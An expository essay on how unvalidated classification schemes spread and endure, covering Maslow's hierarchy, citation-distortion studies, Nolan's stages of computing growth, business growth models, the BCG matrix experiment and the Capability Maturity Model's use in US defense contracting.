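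Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", but that people could report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs were not completely met. Meeting any one need was also linked to well-being largely regardless of whether the other needs were met. These findings count against a strict sequence, though less clearly against Maslow's own version, which allowed for partial satisfaction. The study also measured how people felt, not what they were striving for, so it was a more direct test of whether the needs matter to happiness than of a theory of motivation.

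The order has some support. *Maslow and the motivation hierarchy* reports on questionnaires that measured how far people had satisfied each of the five needs. Satisfaction of each need statistically predicted satisfaction of the next one up, as Maslow would expect. However, all the scales were positively correlated, which could also happen if money, health or a cheerful outlook raised people's satisfaction with everything. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to observe people before and after a need was met.

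Douglas Kenrick and three colleagues tried to rebuild the hierarchy in 2010 using evolutionary biology. They kept the needs at the base but replaced self-actualization at the top with finding a partner, keeping a partner and raising children. They argued that the pursuit of status and mates could explain much of self-actualization. They also drew the layers as overlapping triangles to show that earlier motives stay active when later ones develop, which is closer to what Maslow wrote. The journal printed four commentaries alongside the article, and in their reply Kenrick and his colleagues wrote that "people love a pyramid".

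Their proposal is better grounded in biology, but it does not show that people's motives fall into its seven groups. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes another evolutionary scheme, by the psychologist Daphne Bugental, which has five domains and no hierarchy. So evolutionary reasoning can lead to more than one list, and choosing between them would require the same kinds of tests that Maslow's theory has had.

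### Following citations back to the data

Bridgman and colleagues traced the pyramid by reading letters, speeches and textbooks. Another way to study how a claim is retold is to map which papers cite which. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg did this for a claim about a muscle disease. He collected every paper that made the claim and recorded which earlier papers each one cited in support. In the resulting network, each paper is a node and each citation is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. An investigator can follow the arrows to see whether they lead to data.

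Imagine five papers on whether sitting by a window makes office workers more productive.

- Paper A measured output in one office and found a gain of "up to 10%".
- Paper B is a review. It cites A and gives the gain as 10%.
- Paper C gives the 10% figure with no data and no citation.
- Paper D gives the figure and cites B, C and E.
- Paper E is about office lighting and does not mention the figure.

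A reader can follow four chains to their ends: B to A, D to B to A, D to C, and D to E. Paper D cites three sources as support, but only one leads to any data. Its citation of E is a dead end, a citation to a document that does not contain the claim. Paper B's change from "up to 10%" to 10% is transmutation, in which citation alone turns a tentative or qualified statement into a firm one. Paper D's citations of B and C are amplification, in which citing papers that have no data of their own makes a claim appear better supported.

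Amplification can be fast. If a sixth paper cites only D, it adds three chains, making seven in all, but the only evidence is still the measurement in one office.

Greenberg's real network had 675 citations among 242 papers. The claim was that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease builds up abnormally in the muscle fibers of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Ten papers had data bearing directly on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it and received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The other six, which weakened or contradicted the claim, received 6%. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. Of these patients, 28 had no affected fibers and the other seven had five or fewer.

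Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while chains of supportive citations grew 777-fold to 220,553. About 95% of all chains passed through four review papers by the same research group. The hypothesis mentioned earlier, which came to be treated as fact, was a narrower claim that the protein builds up before other damage appears. Nine of the 37 citations for it pointed to papers that didn't address the claim.

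Greenberg then simulated a network in which every paper making the claim also cited the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became "authorities", as measured by the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages. This suggests that papers looked authoritative because of selective citation rather than the quality of the evidence. The simulation does not establish whether the claim is true, because Greenberg studied belief in it and did no experiments on muscle. Others could also disagree with his judgments about which sentences support the claim, although a second investigator checked his reading of 17% of the papers.

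Surgeons found a similar pattern in their own field. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) reviewed the evidence for removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Treasure and his colleagues had mapped the citations in 51 follow-up studies of the operation. Only two papers cited the one small study that compared patients who had the surgery with patients who did not, and that study had questioned the benefit. Fourteen of the 51 cited a 1944 lecture that had almost nothing to do with the operation, probably because researchers had copied the reference from each other. Treasure had publicly doubted the surgery since 2007, so he was not a neutral observer, but anyone can check the counts.

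Treasure also questioned the "oligometastatic state", a category that had grown up around such treatments and describes patients with only a few secondary tumors. He saw no sign of two separate peaks in the number of tumors per patient, and considered the category an arbitrary convention for identifying people doctors could treat. He accepted defining a condition by its treatment, as doctors do with kidney failure, provided that someone shows the treatment works.

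Nobody seems to have mapped Maslow's citations in this way, but examples of the same distortions are easy to find. *Safety Needs Mediate Stressful Events Induced Mental Disorders* credits the pyramid to Maslow's 1954 book, in which Bridgman and colleagues found no pyramid. It also quotes Maslow as saying that a man may be characterized as living almost for safety alone. Maslow limited this to a man whose lack of safety is "extreme enough and chronic enough", but the quotation drops that condition without marking the omission.

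Some distortions would not show up on a citation map. A writer may learn about an original paper from a later one and cite only the original, a practice that *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls invisible triangular citation. The map then links the writer directly to the original, as if the writer had read it. Textbooks that cite Maslow for "social" needs may have been written this way. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes software intended to detect citations that misreport their sources. Such software compares the text of the citing and cited documents, so it could catch errors that a citation map would miss.

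### Two figures on irrigation

In the irrigation study mentioned earlier, Puy and colleagues applied Greenberg's method on a much larger scale. They investigated the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and the ground. Policymakers and modelers rely on both figures. The World Bank, for example, has used the 70% figure to argue that water will have to move from farms to cities and industry.

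The researchers compiled 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024, of which 768 concerned the food figure and 2,925 the water figure. Some made the claim, and others were included because someone had cited them for it. In each network, about 30% of the documents were endpoints, where a chain of citations stopped. Only the 1.5% mentioned earlier held supporting data, though the number of endpoints could give the impression that many people had confirmed the figures independently.

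For the food figure, 40% of citation paths ended in documents that did not contain the number, and another 40% ended in documents that gave it without data or a source. For the water figure, both shares were 30%. Together these give the study's headline result that 60 to 80% of paths end without supporting data. That total could be too high, because the formula printed in the methods section counts documents that lead to each kind of endpoint, and a document with several citations could be counted twice. It could also be too low, since 11% of paths ended in documents the researchers could not obtain, some of which may also lack data.

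At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, which the report does not contain. One paper supported the 70% figure with 23 citations, but none of the 39 longer citation chains that began with that paper ended in original data. The earliest original source for the 40% figure was a Soviet hydrologist's forecast of how much of the world's grain would need irrigation in 2000. Later writers applied the figure to all crops in their own time. Others confused water withdrawn with water consumed, although much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers.

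A poorly sourced figure may still be roughly right. The water and food figures had similarly weak citation trails, so Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares many times, varying the inputs across the available data sets and models. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, with 95% of the results between 70% and 85%, so the familiar 70% is plausible and may be a little low. The share of wheat and maize grown under irrigation ranged from 18% to 50%, with four-fifths of the results below 40%, so the food figure is probably too high.

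None of these citation studies covers a taxonomy of AI risks. Researchers could apply the method to one by checking whether the documents cited for a risk category contain test results, expert judgment or just an earlier version of the same list. Missing citations could be an obstacle, since policy documents in the irrigation study rarely cited any source for the two figures. Without citations to follow, researchers would have to compare wording and dates, as Bridgman and colleagues did with the names of Maslow's needs.

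### Maslow and the five adoption questions

Managers took up the hierarchy before anyone had tested it. In 1957, McGregor asked Maslow whether any further research supported self-actualization. Maslow praised McGregor's speech and promised to send his recent papers, but he had done no further research on the theory and had lost interest in testing it. The earliest workplace test that Bridgman and colleagues list appeared in 1961, four years after the speech reached the American Management Association. The textbook boom came later still, when many of the test results were already disappointing.

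The caveats disappeared in print, and in McGregor's case we know exactly when. Maslow's critics and admirers both worked from the simplified version, so many common objections to the hierarchy apply more to McGregor's account than to the 1943 paper.

Consultants gained a memorable diagram to show clients, textbook publishers an easy opening for the chapter on motivation, and academics a theory they could extend. Maslow benefited too, because businesses offered him admiration and paid work when he felt neglected by other psychologists and had money troubles and poor health. He lived for ten years after McDermid's article, and the historians found no sign that he objected to the pyramid. But unlike the publisher of the Myers-Briggs, he did not produce the favorable evidence. Academics with no stake in the theory did most of the testing, although one of them, Clayton Alderfer, went on to promote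 a rival theory with three needs instead of five.

University courses helped establish Maslow's pyramid partly as a contract or law might have, by requiring students to learn it whether or not they believed it. A diagram with five labeled layers also makes an easy exam question. Contracts and laws themselves play no part in the history that Bridgman and colleagues tell.

Researchers at first blamed contrary results on the studies rather than the theory. By the late 1970s many had begun to lose faith in it, but textbook authors kept the pyramid as a first step toward more sophisticated theories and printed the criticisms beside it. A few writers have proposed dropping the hierarchy from textbooks. Bridgman and colleagues would rather have students read Maslow's 1943 paper, and would replace the pyramid with a ladder, on which a climber uses several rungs at once and can go down as well as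 up. A ladder would represent Maslow's theory more accurately, but it would not strengthen the evidence for his order of needs.

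## Stage models in consulting and management

Businesses use many schemes that resemble Maslow's hierarchy. *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (Poeppelbuss, Niehaves and colleagues, 2011) lists the hierarchy among the early roots of maturity models, which set out stages for an organization to move through. Another root is a 1973 model by Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School, which describes the stages companies go through as they learn to use computers. It became the best-known model of its kind and the basis of a consulting business, but most researchers who tested it found little support for the stages.

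### Reading stages off a spending curve

Nolan wanted to know why companies so often mismanaged their computers. He studied three large companies and plotted each one's computing spending over the years. The lines were S-shaped, with spending rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Nolan had trained as an industrial engineer and associated such curves with learning, so he concluded that the spending reflected what each company was learning about computers. David Robinson, a manager at the consulting firm that Nolan went on to lead, told this story to British computing managers in a talk included in the Butler Cox Foundation's *Management Conference Transcript* (1979).

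He took three turning points in the curve as signs that companies had changed how they managed computing. These points divided the curve into four stages, which he called initiation, contagion, control and integration. In 1974 he and Cyrus Gibson added an explanation, in which new technology pushes computing to grow and managers' controls hold it back.

An S-curve does not contain stages in any obvious sense. The usual formula for one is

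B(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where B is the budget at time t, K is the level at which it finally settles, r sets the speed of growth and m is the midpoint. Growth picks up most sharply when the budget is at 21% of K, is fastest at 50%, and slows most sharply at 79%. These are convenient places to divide the curve, but nothing abrupt happens at any of them. Almost anything that starts small and runs into a limit will follow a similar curve, whether or not anybody is learning. Managers also cannot tell where they are on the curve until they know K. A company that spends $2 million a year is near the first turning point if its budget will settle at $10 million, but already halfway up if it will settle at $4 million.

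Nolan began expanding the model to six stages around 1975, and the *Harvard Business Review* published the full version in 1979. Robinson described the stages as follows.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | One department, usually accounting, gets a computer and uses it for payroll. Spending is steady. |
| 2. Contagion | Programs spread to other departments with few controls. Spending rises by 20% to 40% a year. |
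| 3. Control | Senior managers hold spending down while the computing staff start to rebuild badly designed programs. |
| 4. Integration | Other departments see what the new databases can do and offer to pay for more. Spending again rises by 20% to 40% a year. |
| 5. Data administration | Departments learn to share data, and growth in spending slows. |
| 6. Maturity | Departments answer for how they use computing, and the computing staff answer for the data. |

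A single S-curve levels off in its fourth section, but spending in the new fourth stage rose sharply again, so the longer model needed a second curve. When someone in the audience asked whether there were endless S-curves ahead, Robinson replied that another set of stages might follow, but not for 15 or 20 years. With enough S-curves, the model could fit almost any spending history.

The last two stages were largely forecasts. Robinson said few organizations had moved into stage 5 and described stage 6 as what his firm thought would come. He also said Nolan hurried past stage 4 in his early talks because "we did not know what it was". Yet Robinson called the model an accepted theory and said an IBM study of about 6,000 customers had validated both the four-stage and six-stage versions. That study dates from 1977, when hardly any companies could have passed through all six stages.

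### What the model told managers to do

Robinson told his audience that a company cannot skip a stage but can get through each one with less trouble if it knows which stage it is in. His firm therefore began by assessing a company's programs, its computing staff and technology, its controls, and its users' knowledge. He advised companies early in stage 2 to give their departments basic, useful programs before experimenting with new equipment. Companies in stage 3 should find a way to rebuild their old programs without making everyone else wait three years for anything new, he said. The 1979 article also advised companies to identify the stage of each operating unit, plan how to manage data, and make sure a committee of senior managers worked effectively.

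Some of this is sensible advice for companies at any stage, and Robinson did not compare companies that had followed the model with companies that had not.

He also allowed for considerable variation. Stage 2 could last from three to eight years, divisions of one company could be at different stages, and the four things his firm assessed could be at different stages within one division. This made the model more realistic but harder to refute, because when a company did not fit, a consultant could explain it as a mixture of stages.

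### How Nolan's stages fared in tests

Researchers did not find the S-curve in the computing budgets of California counties, and their results did not support basing a stage model on budgets. They added that stages of some other kind might still exist. *Stages of growth*, an article from the period in the trade magazine Datamation, noted that the curve seemed to vary by industry and region, and that many government agencies' computing budgets were barely keeping up with inflation.

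Nolan also published benchmarks by which managers could recognize each stage. If the stages are real, a company's benchmarks should mostly indicate the same stage. Drury (1983), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, could not validate the model using the whole set of benchmarks for each stage. However, individual benchmarks were related to various problems of managing computing, so a manager might learn something from one without knowing the company's stage.

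Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, reported more favorable results. They surveyed computer users and computing managers to test whether Nolan's benchmarks of maturity predicted user satisfaction. Each benchmark was a weak predictor by itself, but as a group they had a statistically significant relationship with satisfaction. The study used canonical analysis, which weights two sets of measurements so that they correlate as strongly as possible. Weights fitted to one sample usually work less well in the next, so the result needed repeating. It suggests that the benchmarks measure something users care about, but a company could have satisfied users without having gone through Nolan's stages in order.

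John King and Kenneth Kraemer criticized the assumptions of Nolan's model in 1984. They argued that a budget is a poor stand-in for everything that happens to computing in an organization, and that user demand matters as well as new technology. The model also assumed that top managers agree on what computing is for and will learn how best to control it, although experts had competing theories about how to do that. They also objected that Nolan described where companies would end up without explaining in detail how they would get there. The only practical test was to wait and see if the model's predictions came true, and by 1984 they had not. King and Kraemer still thought the model was a helpful way to organize one's thinking.

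Poeppelbuss and colleagues cite this critique and a 1984 paper by Izak Benbasat and colleagues for the complaint that maturity models oversimplify reality and lack an empirical foundation.

Rockart and Flannery (1981), in *The Management of End User Computing*, wrote that Nolan's stage model "rang true to practitioners" despite a small research base and some jeers from academics. They thought the same four stages would apply when staff outside the computing department began to use computers directly. At one large company, this kind of use was growing by almost 25% a year while the total computing budget grew by 10%. Rockart and Flannery placed six of the seven companies they were studying in stage 2 and warned that a harsh stage 3 could stop worthwhile projects. The warning may have been useful, but most theories would predict fast growth in a popular new tool, so the growth is weak evidence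 for Nolan's.

### One hundred and four models of business growth

Other scholars have proposed stages through which a whole business grows. *A terminal assessment of stages theory* (Levie and Lichtenstein, 2010) collected 104 such models published between 1962 and 2006. Fifty were presented as applying to any firm, and the rest covered particular kinds, such as technology companies. Most of the general models had three, four or five stages, but others had as many as eleven. The models also used different features to distinguish one stage from another. The most common was how formal a firm's systems were.

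The models differ in more than how finely they divide the same stages. If one author had only split a stage that another left whole, the descriptions would match once the split stages were put back together, and Levie and Lichtenstein found no such agreement. Later authors did not converge on one number of stages either. Levie and Lichtenstein also report that the total number of models rose from 11 in 1970 to 35 in 1980, 68 in 1990 and 104 in 2006. This is weaker evidence, because a running total can never fall, even if everybody comes to agree. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the models had no theoretical connection to any earlier stage model, which means many authors were starting afresh instead of improving on earlier work.

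Most of the theory behind these models compares a firm to a living thing. In presenting an influential 1967 model, Gordon Lippitt and Warren Schmidt quoted the writer John Gardner as saying that organizations have a life cycle, like people and plants. They left out the middle of the passage, in which Gardner said that an organization's cycle "isn't even approximately predictable" and that organizations can renew themselves. Another author credited a 1973 book by Eric Rhenman with a four-stage model, but Levie and Lichtenstein found no such stages in it. Rhenman had argued against the idea that organizations share common stages.

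Most of the tests that Levie and Lichtenstein reviewed contradicted the idea that firms grow through stages in a fixed order. One study tracked 36 firms and found that they jumped suddenly between a limited number of forms, in no set sequence. Another followed 93 high-technology firms for ten years and found that fewer than a third grew in a way that resembled a life cycle. The part of the theory that survived is that a growing firm operates in recognizably different ways at different times. A consultant may therefore describe a firm's present state correctly but wrongly predict what comes next.

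Kazanjian and Drazin (1989), in *An Empirical Test of a Stage of Growth Progression Model*, reported some of the best evidence for an order. They followed 71 new ventures in computers and electronics and predicted that each would pass through conception and development, commercialization, growth and stability. Their hypotheses were supported, although some firms did not progress as expected. They measured success with a statistic called del:

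del = 1 − (observed errors / errors expected by chance)

An error is a firm that ends up in a stage the model rules out. If chance would produce 40 errors and only 20 occur, del is 0.5. "Chance" here means that a firm's earlier stage gives no information about its later one. Doing better than chance is easy because most firms change little in a year or two, so it matters a great deal how firms that stay in the same stage are treated. Drazin and Kazanjian reanalyzed the study of 36 firms in 1990, and according to Levie and Lichtenstein, their conclusion depended on an arbitrary choice about how to weight those firms.

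Levie and Lichtenstein consider the support from the 71 ventures modest because many firms fell into the error categories and some moved backward. The ventures also came from only two industries. The results suggest that young technology firms tend to develop in a typical order, which is a much weaker claim than saying that all businesses must develop that way.

### Why founders can place their own firms

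A 1994 study that Levie and Lichtenstein cite found that nearly 40% of companies did not follow the sequence predicted by a five-stage model, even though every founder could say without ambiguity which stage their company was in. The researchers concluded that the phrase "stages of growth" might be misleading.

The founders' answers show only that the descriptions made sense to them. A founder who reads five descriptions, running from a small new firm to a large established one, will usually find that one fits better than the others. The same founder could probably choose just as easily from three stages or six, and textbooks offer both. If founders would be equally confident about several incompatible schemes, their confidence cannot show which scheme, if any, is right. It is evidence of face validity, as when people recognize themselves in a personality report.

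A better test would have an outsider classify each company from its records, without knowing the founder's answer. If the two often agreed, that would show that the categories are reliable. Researchers could then check whether a company's stage predicts its next problems better than its age and number of employees do. If it does not, the stages are just another way of describing the company's size.

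Larry Greiner, whose 1972 model inspired more of the 104 models than any other, took face validity as evidence of actual validity. He hoped readers would find his stages "obvious and natural" and called this reaction a useful test of the model's validity. He later acknowledged that his sample was small and that the model needed a larger and more systematic study.

### An experiment in which a classification made decisions worse

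Researchers tested whether an unvalidated scheme is harmless when managers use it only to start a conversation. They used another consulting classification, the growth-share matrix of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sorts a company's products into four boxes by the growth of the market and the product's share relative to its main competitor. "Stars" have a high share of a fast-growing market, "question marks" a low share of a fast-growing market, "cash cows" a high share of a slow-growing market, and "dogs" a low share of a slow-growing market. The usual advice is to invest in stars, take money out of cash cows and avoid spending on dogs.

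Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making*, told 1,015 students and managers in six countries to maximize profits by choosing one of two investments. One was to spend $1.8 million on advertising for a star, which would bring in $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $100,000 in each of the next eight. The other was to spend $1.5 million on a cheaper way of making a dog, which would save $500,000 a year for ten years. Money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 12% a year, the returns on the star are worth about $1.0 million today, a little over half the amount invested, and those on the dog are worth about $2.8 million, nearly twice the amount invested.

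The researchers assigned people at random to receive a textbook description of the matrix, an explanation of how to calculate present value, or neither.

| Information received | People | Chose the losing star |
|---|---|---|
| BCG matrix | 296 | 63.5% |
| Present value | 232 | 37.1% |
| Neither | 228 | 44.7% |

The matrix raised the share of bad choices by about 19 percentage points. Across all groups, 87% of people who used the matrix in their reasoning chose the star, compared with 15% of those who worked out the profits. This second comparison is less trustworthy because people chose their own method, and those who used the matrix may already have been worse at arithmetic.

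Participants might have used the matrix only because the experimenters had given it to them. To check this, Armstrong and Brodie ran a further experiment with 118 middle managers, some of whom received both the matrix and a profit-based method. In that group, 60% chose the star, almost the same as the 62% among managers who received only the matrix. Among those who received only the profit-based method, 36% chose it.

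But Armstrong and Brodie had designed the case so that the matrix's advice would be wrong, and neither they nor their colleagues could devise a case in which the matrix would lead to better decisions. The experiment therefore shows that the labels can distract people from the figures, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real companies, where the matrix and the figures may agree. In *Portfolio Planning Methods* (2004), a reply to their critic Robin Wensley, Armstrong and Brodie agreed that their study was flawed and that managers probably misuse such methods.

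Armstrong and Brodie could find only one field study of the matrix. In that study, firms using the matrix earned a lower return on capital than others, but they may have adopted it because they were already doing badly. Armstrong and Brodie also surveyed 175 business students, and 66% thought the matrix would improve decisions in certain circumstances, though they could not say which. When asked for their evidence, most cited a textbook or an instructor.

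### Management fashion and the demand for stages

*Management fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) offers one explanation for why managers adopt such schemes. A management fashion is a passing belief, shared by many managers, that some technique is at the forefront of progress. Consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press set these fashions. They compete to sense what managers are beginning to want and to describe a technique that seems to provide it, rather than simply forcing techniques on gullible managers. Organizations want to appear rational and up to date, so managers may adopt a technique partly for how it looks to others.

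In the 1970s, computing managers had rising budgets, disappointed users and bosses who did not understand what they did. In Nolan's model, these troubles were normal and would lead to something better. Robinson said his firm's consultants could explain to senior managers why the computing department behaved as it did. A manager whose project was late could now present the delay as part of a stage that every company goes through. In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), Abrahamson clarified that fashions respond to real problems as well as to managers' psychological weaknesses. Managers' difficulties with computers were one such problem.

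The theory is better at explaining why stage models rise than why they last. Fashions should pass, but business schools were still teaching the BCG matrix more than 20 years after managers began to use it. Stage models may last partly because they have few competitors. *Analysing Stages of IT Development* cites a 1994 paper by Andrew Friedman, who said that Nolan's was the only explicit model of how computing departments develop over time. Managers who want a forecast may accept a doubtful one if there is no alternative. Teaching probably helps too, since students can go on to use a scheme at work without ever looking for evidence for it.

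Nolan had no commercial interest in his model when he published the four-stage version, but he was leading a consulting firm that used it when he published the six-stage version. University of Washington's *Richard L. Nolan* lists him as an associate professor at Harvard from 1969 to 1977 and as chairman of the firm, Nolan, Norton & Company, from 1977 to 1991. By 1979 the firm based most of its work on the stages and had applied them in more than 50 large organizations. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought the company in 1987, according to Cutter's *Richard Nolan*, which calls the stages "one of the most widely used management frameworks" for planning computing.

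### Stage models and the adoption questions

Consultants were using Nolan's stages widely before Drury tested the benchmarks, and most of their evidence came from their own clients or from IBM. The BCG matrix had been in use even longer, for two decades, when Armstrong and Brodie searched for studies of its value. They found one, which was unfavorable.

Caveats disappeared when people repeated the models, as in the quotation from Gardner. Robinson's slides called Nolan's model both a "hypothesis" and "the accepted organization theory". The developers of the BCG matrix warned against using it as a guide to action, and one of them called it "misused and overexposed". A survey of 34 British business schools found that all of them taught the matrix but teachers seldom discussed such warnings.

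These schemes brought consulting firms clients and gave textbook authors a simple way to organize a chapter. IBM, which sold computers, also had reason to welcome a theory in which computing budgets rise again after a period of restraint. Most of the unfavorable tests came from academics, who can have interests too. Levie and Lichtenstein, for example, used their review to introduce a rival theory in which a firm moves between states in no fixed order.

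Managers could ignore Nolan's stages, but they were less free to ignore the Capability Maturity Model, a later scheme, also with numbered levels, for rating software organizations.

Contrary evidence led many people to build new stage models instead of giving up on stages. *Analysing Stages of IT Development* names several groups of authors who based their models on Nolan's, and Poeppelbuss and colleagues found 76 articles on maturity models in leading journals and conference proceedings between 1996 and 2010. Few of these articles drew on any theory of how to design such models or why organizations adopt them. BCG has been more open to revising its scheme. BCG (2014) sorted every publicly listed American company into the boxes of its matrix and reported that market share, one of the matrix's two dimensions, had become less important since the matrix was created.

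## How contracts, standards and official manuals keep a scheme in use

Once officials have written a taxonomy into a contract, a standard or a manual, people may keep using it for decades whatever they think of it. A manager who doubted Nolan's stages could stop using them, but a software company that wanted work from the US military in the late 1990s had much less choice about the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), because military buyers used its ratings to choose contractors.

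### From an official need to a scheme that is hard to replace

This usually starts when an official body has to sort things and has no accepted way to do it. A defense department must tell good contractors from bad ones, and an insurer must decide which illnesses to pay for. Lawmakers who regulate frontier AI have had a similar problem. The officials adopt an existing scheme or pay someone to develop one. Companies and professionals then comply, either because they would otherwise be ineligible or because it makes them look competent. They train staff in the scheme, design forms and software around it, and fill their records with its categories. If someone later proposes a better scheme, switching means retraining people, rewriting contracts and no longer being able to compare new records with old ones.

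*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organizations in the same field more alike, even as each tries to change. In the coercive process, organizations give in to someone they depend on, such as a government customer. In the mimetic process, managers who are unsure what to do copy organizations that seem successful. In the normative process, professionals with the same training bring the same methods to every employer. All three can spread a practice whether it works or has never been tested. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, describes the related idea that organizations conform to "rationalized myths", widely shared beliefs about what a proper organization looks like. The theory is less useful for predicting when a scheme will fall out of use because, as Beckert (2010) points out, researchers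 in this tradition have concentrated on how organizations become similar, not on how they diverge.

Bowker and Star add that a classification can become infrastructure, like plumbing, which people depend on and seldom notice until it breaks. New systems then have to fit what is already installed. One of their examples is the death certificate. A 1927 manual for recording simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. Doctors mostly find the task dull and have favorite codes, and the causes they record often differ from autopsy findings. Health authorities compile the statistics anyway. Bowker and Star call this "the substitution of precision for validity", a phrase they take from two critics of psychiatric diagnosis.

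People still need standards. Medieval builders put up Chartres cathedral without standard measurements, but a modern housing development needs pipes, screws and timber from many suppliers to fit together. Shared categories are useful in the same way. Two hospitals that sort deaths differently cannot compare their death rates, however good each system is.

### The Capability Maturity Model

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Defense Department, began work on the model in 1986 after a request for a way to assess the federal government's software contractors. Watts Humphrey brought the basic idea from IBM, where his team had adapted five stages of quality management from a 1979 book by Philip Crosby. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) described the model's five levels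 as follows.

| Level | How the organization develops software |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | It has few defined processes, and success depends on individuals. |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers track cost and schedule and can repeat earlier successes on similar projects. |
| 3. Defined | Every project uses a version of one documented, organization-wide process. |
| 4. Managed | Staff measure quality in detail and use the measurements to control the work. |
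| 5. Optimizing | Staff use measurements and trials of new ideas to keep improving the process. |

An organization reaches a level by meeting all the goals in each of that level's "key process areas". Level 2 has six areas, including project planning and quality assurance. A company that does well in five and fails the sixth therefore gets the same Level 1 rating as a company that fails all six.

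Paulk and colleagues made testable predictions that as an organization matures, its projects should finish closer to their targets, their results should vary less, and costs and development times should fall. They acknowledged that Levels 4 and 5 were "relatively unknown territory", which they had defined partly by analogy with other industries because so few software organizations had reached them. They advised against skipping levels but accepted that a Level 1 company could benefit from individual practices listed at higher levels.

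#### How the ratings entered contracts

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) released a questionnaire in 1987 as a simple way to find weaknesses, but Paulk and colleagues complained that people too often treated it as the maturity model itself. In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined the statistical reliability of the grades that evaluators gave contractors and concluded that the Defense Department should abandon the system. Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in *Comments on 'a critical look'* that the SEI instructed its evaluators not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades.

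Buyers still used the ratings to choose contractors. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reported that by the mid-1990s the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores in deciding who won contracts, and that organizations had come under pressure to reach Level 3 even though the assumptions behind that level lacked adequate evidence. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook*, a 1999 Pentagon memo set full compliance with Level 3, or an equivalent, as the goal for major programs. Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002) reported that agencies often relied on ratings that vendors advertised, some of which were doubtful.

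A defense planning document, *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection* (1998), shows how records and staff accumulate around such a scheme, in this case one that helped decide who got defense work. Different agencies were evaluating the same contractors so often that officials set up a central store of past results. Each buying center was to designate an office to coordinate evaluations, and requests for bids had to include wording that allowed reuse. But the planners treated only the evaluators' observations as generally reusable, not the ratings. Two teams could look at the same observations and disagree about whether a contractor had met a requirement, and this reliability problem was part of the reason the planners excluded the ratings.

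#### Evidence that maturity pays

As late as 1995, the SEI's own report *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson et al.) acknowledged that "very little published evidence" existed about the model's effects. To help fill the gap, the SEI had surveyed 138 people in 56 organizations that had been assessed. At Level 3, 80% of respondents rated their ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at Level 1. For staff morale, the figures were 60% and 23%. Everyone at Level 3 rated their products good or excellent, but so did about three-quarters of people at Level 1. Customer satisfaction dipped at Level 2, which the model does not predict.

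The respondents were judging their own organizations and knew what level they were at. Published case studies show even better results but deserve less weight. El Emam and Briand (1997) list a division of Hughes Aircraft that spent $400,000 on a two-year program and reported savings of $2 million a year, and one at Raytheon that reported a return of $7.70 for every dollar spent. Goldenson and colleagues explain that nearly all such reports are success stories because companies seldom publicize a failed program, and badly run companies rarely keep the records that would reveal a failure.

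Studies of project records are more convincing. El Emam and Briand cite an analysis of past Air Force contracts in which projects at more mature organizations generally came closer to their planned cost and schedule. In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 software products from one large company. They found that higher maturity went with better quality, and that the savings from better quality more than made up for the effort the extra discipline took. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at Level 5 in four organizations and found that most of the factors thought to drive effort, quality and development time mattered less at that level. They included no projects from lower levels, so they could not compare the levels directly.

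Together, these studies make it likely that disciplined software development improves results. They give less support to the five levels themselves, because a well-run company would probably both earn a higher rating and finish on time. They also do not show that the Pentagon was right to set its cutoff at Level 3. That would require evidence that companies just above the cutoff outperform those just below it by enough to justify losing the lower-rated companies' bids.

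El Emam and Briand report that organizations took an average of 30 months to move from Level 1 to Level 2, and 25 months to move from Level 2 to Level 3. A company that had spent more than four years reaching Level 3 had good reason to want the requirement to stay, since it kept out competitors that had not reached that level.

#### Where the model stands now

The model's defenders and critics never settled the argument about its foundations. Curtis argued that it applies established principles of quality management to software and had been shown to improve performance. The software tester behind Satisfice, reposting his 1994 attack on the model, compared it to ancient medicine based on the four humors and said that almost none of his clients mention it anymore. Bollinger and McGowan moved partway toward the defenders. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (2009), an update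 to their original article, they were still astonished that 85 yes-or-no questions could bar a company from bidding. But they called the model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), "our current best answer" to the question of what minimum constraints important software needs.

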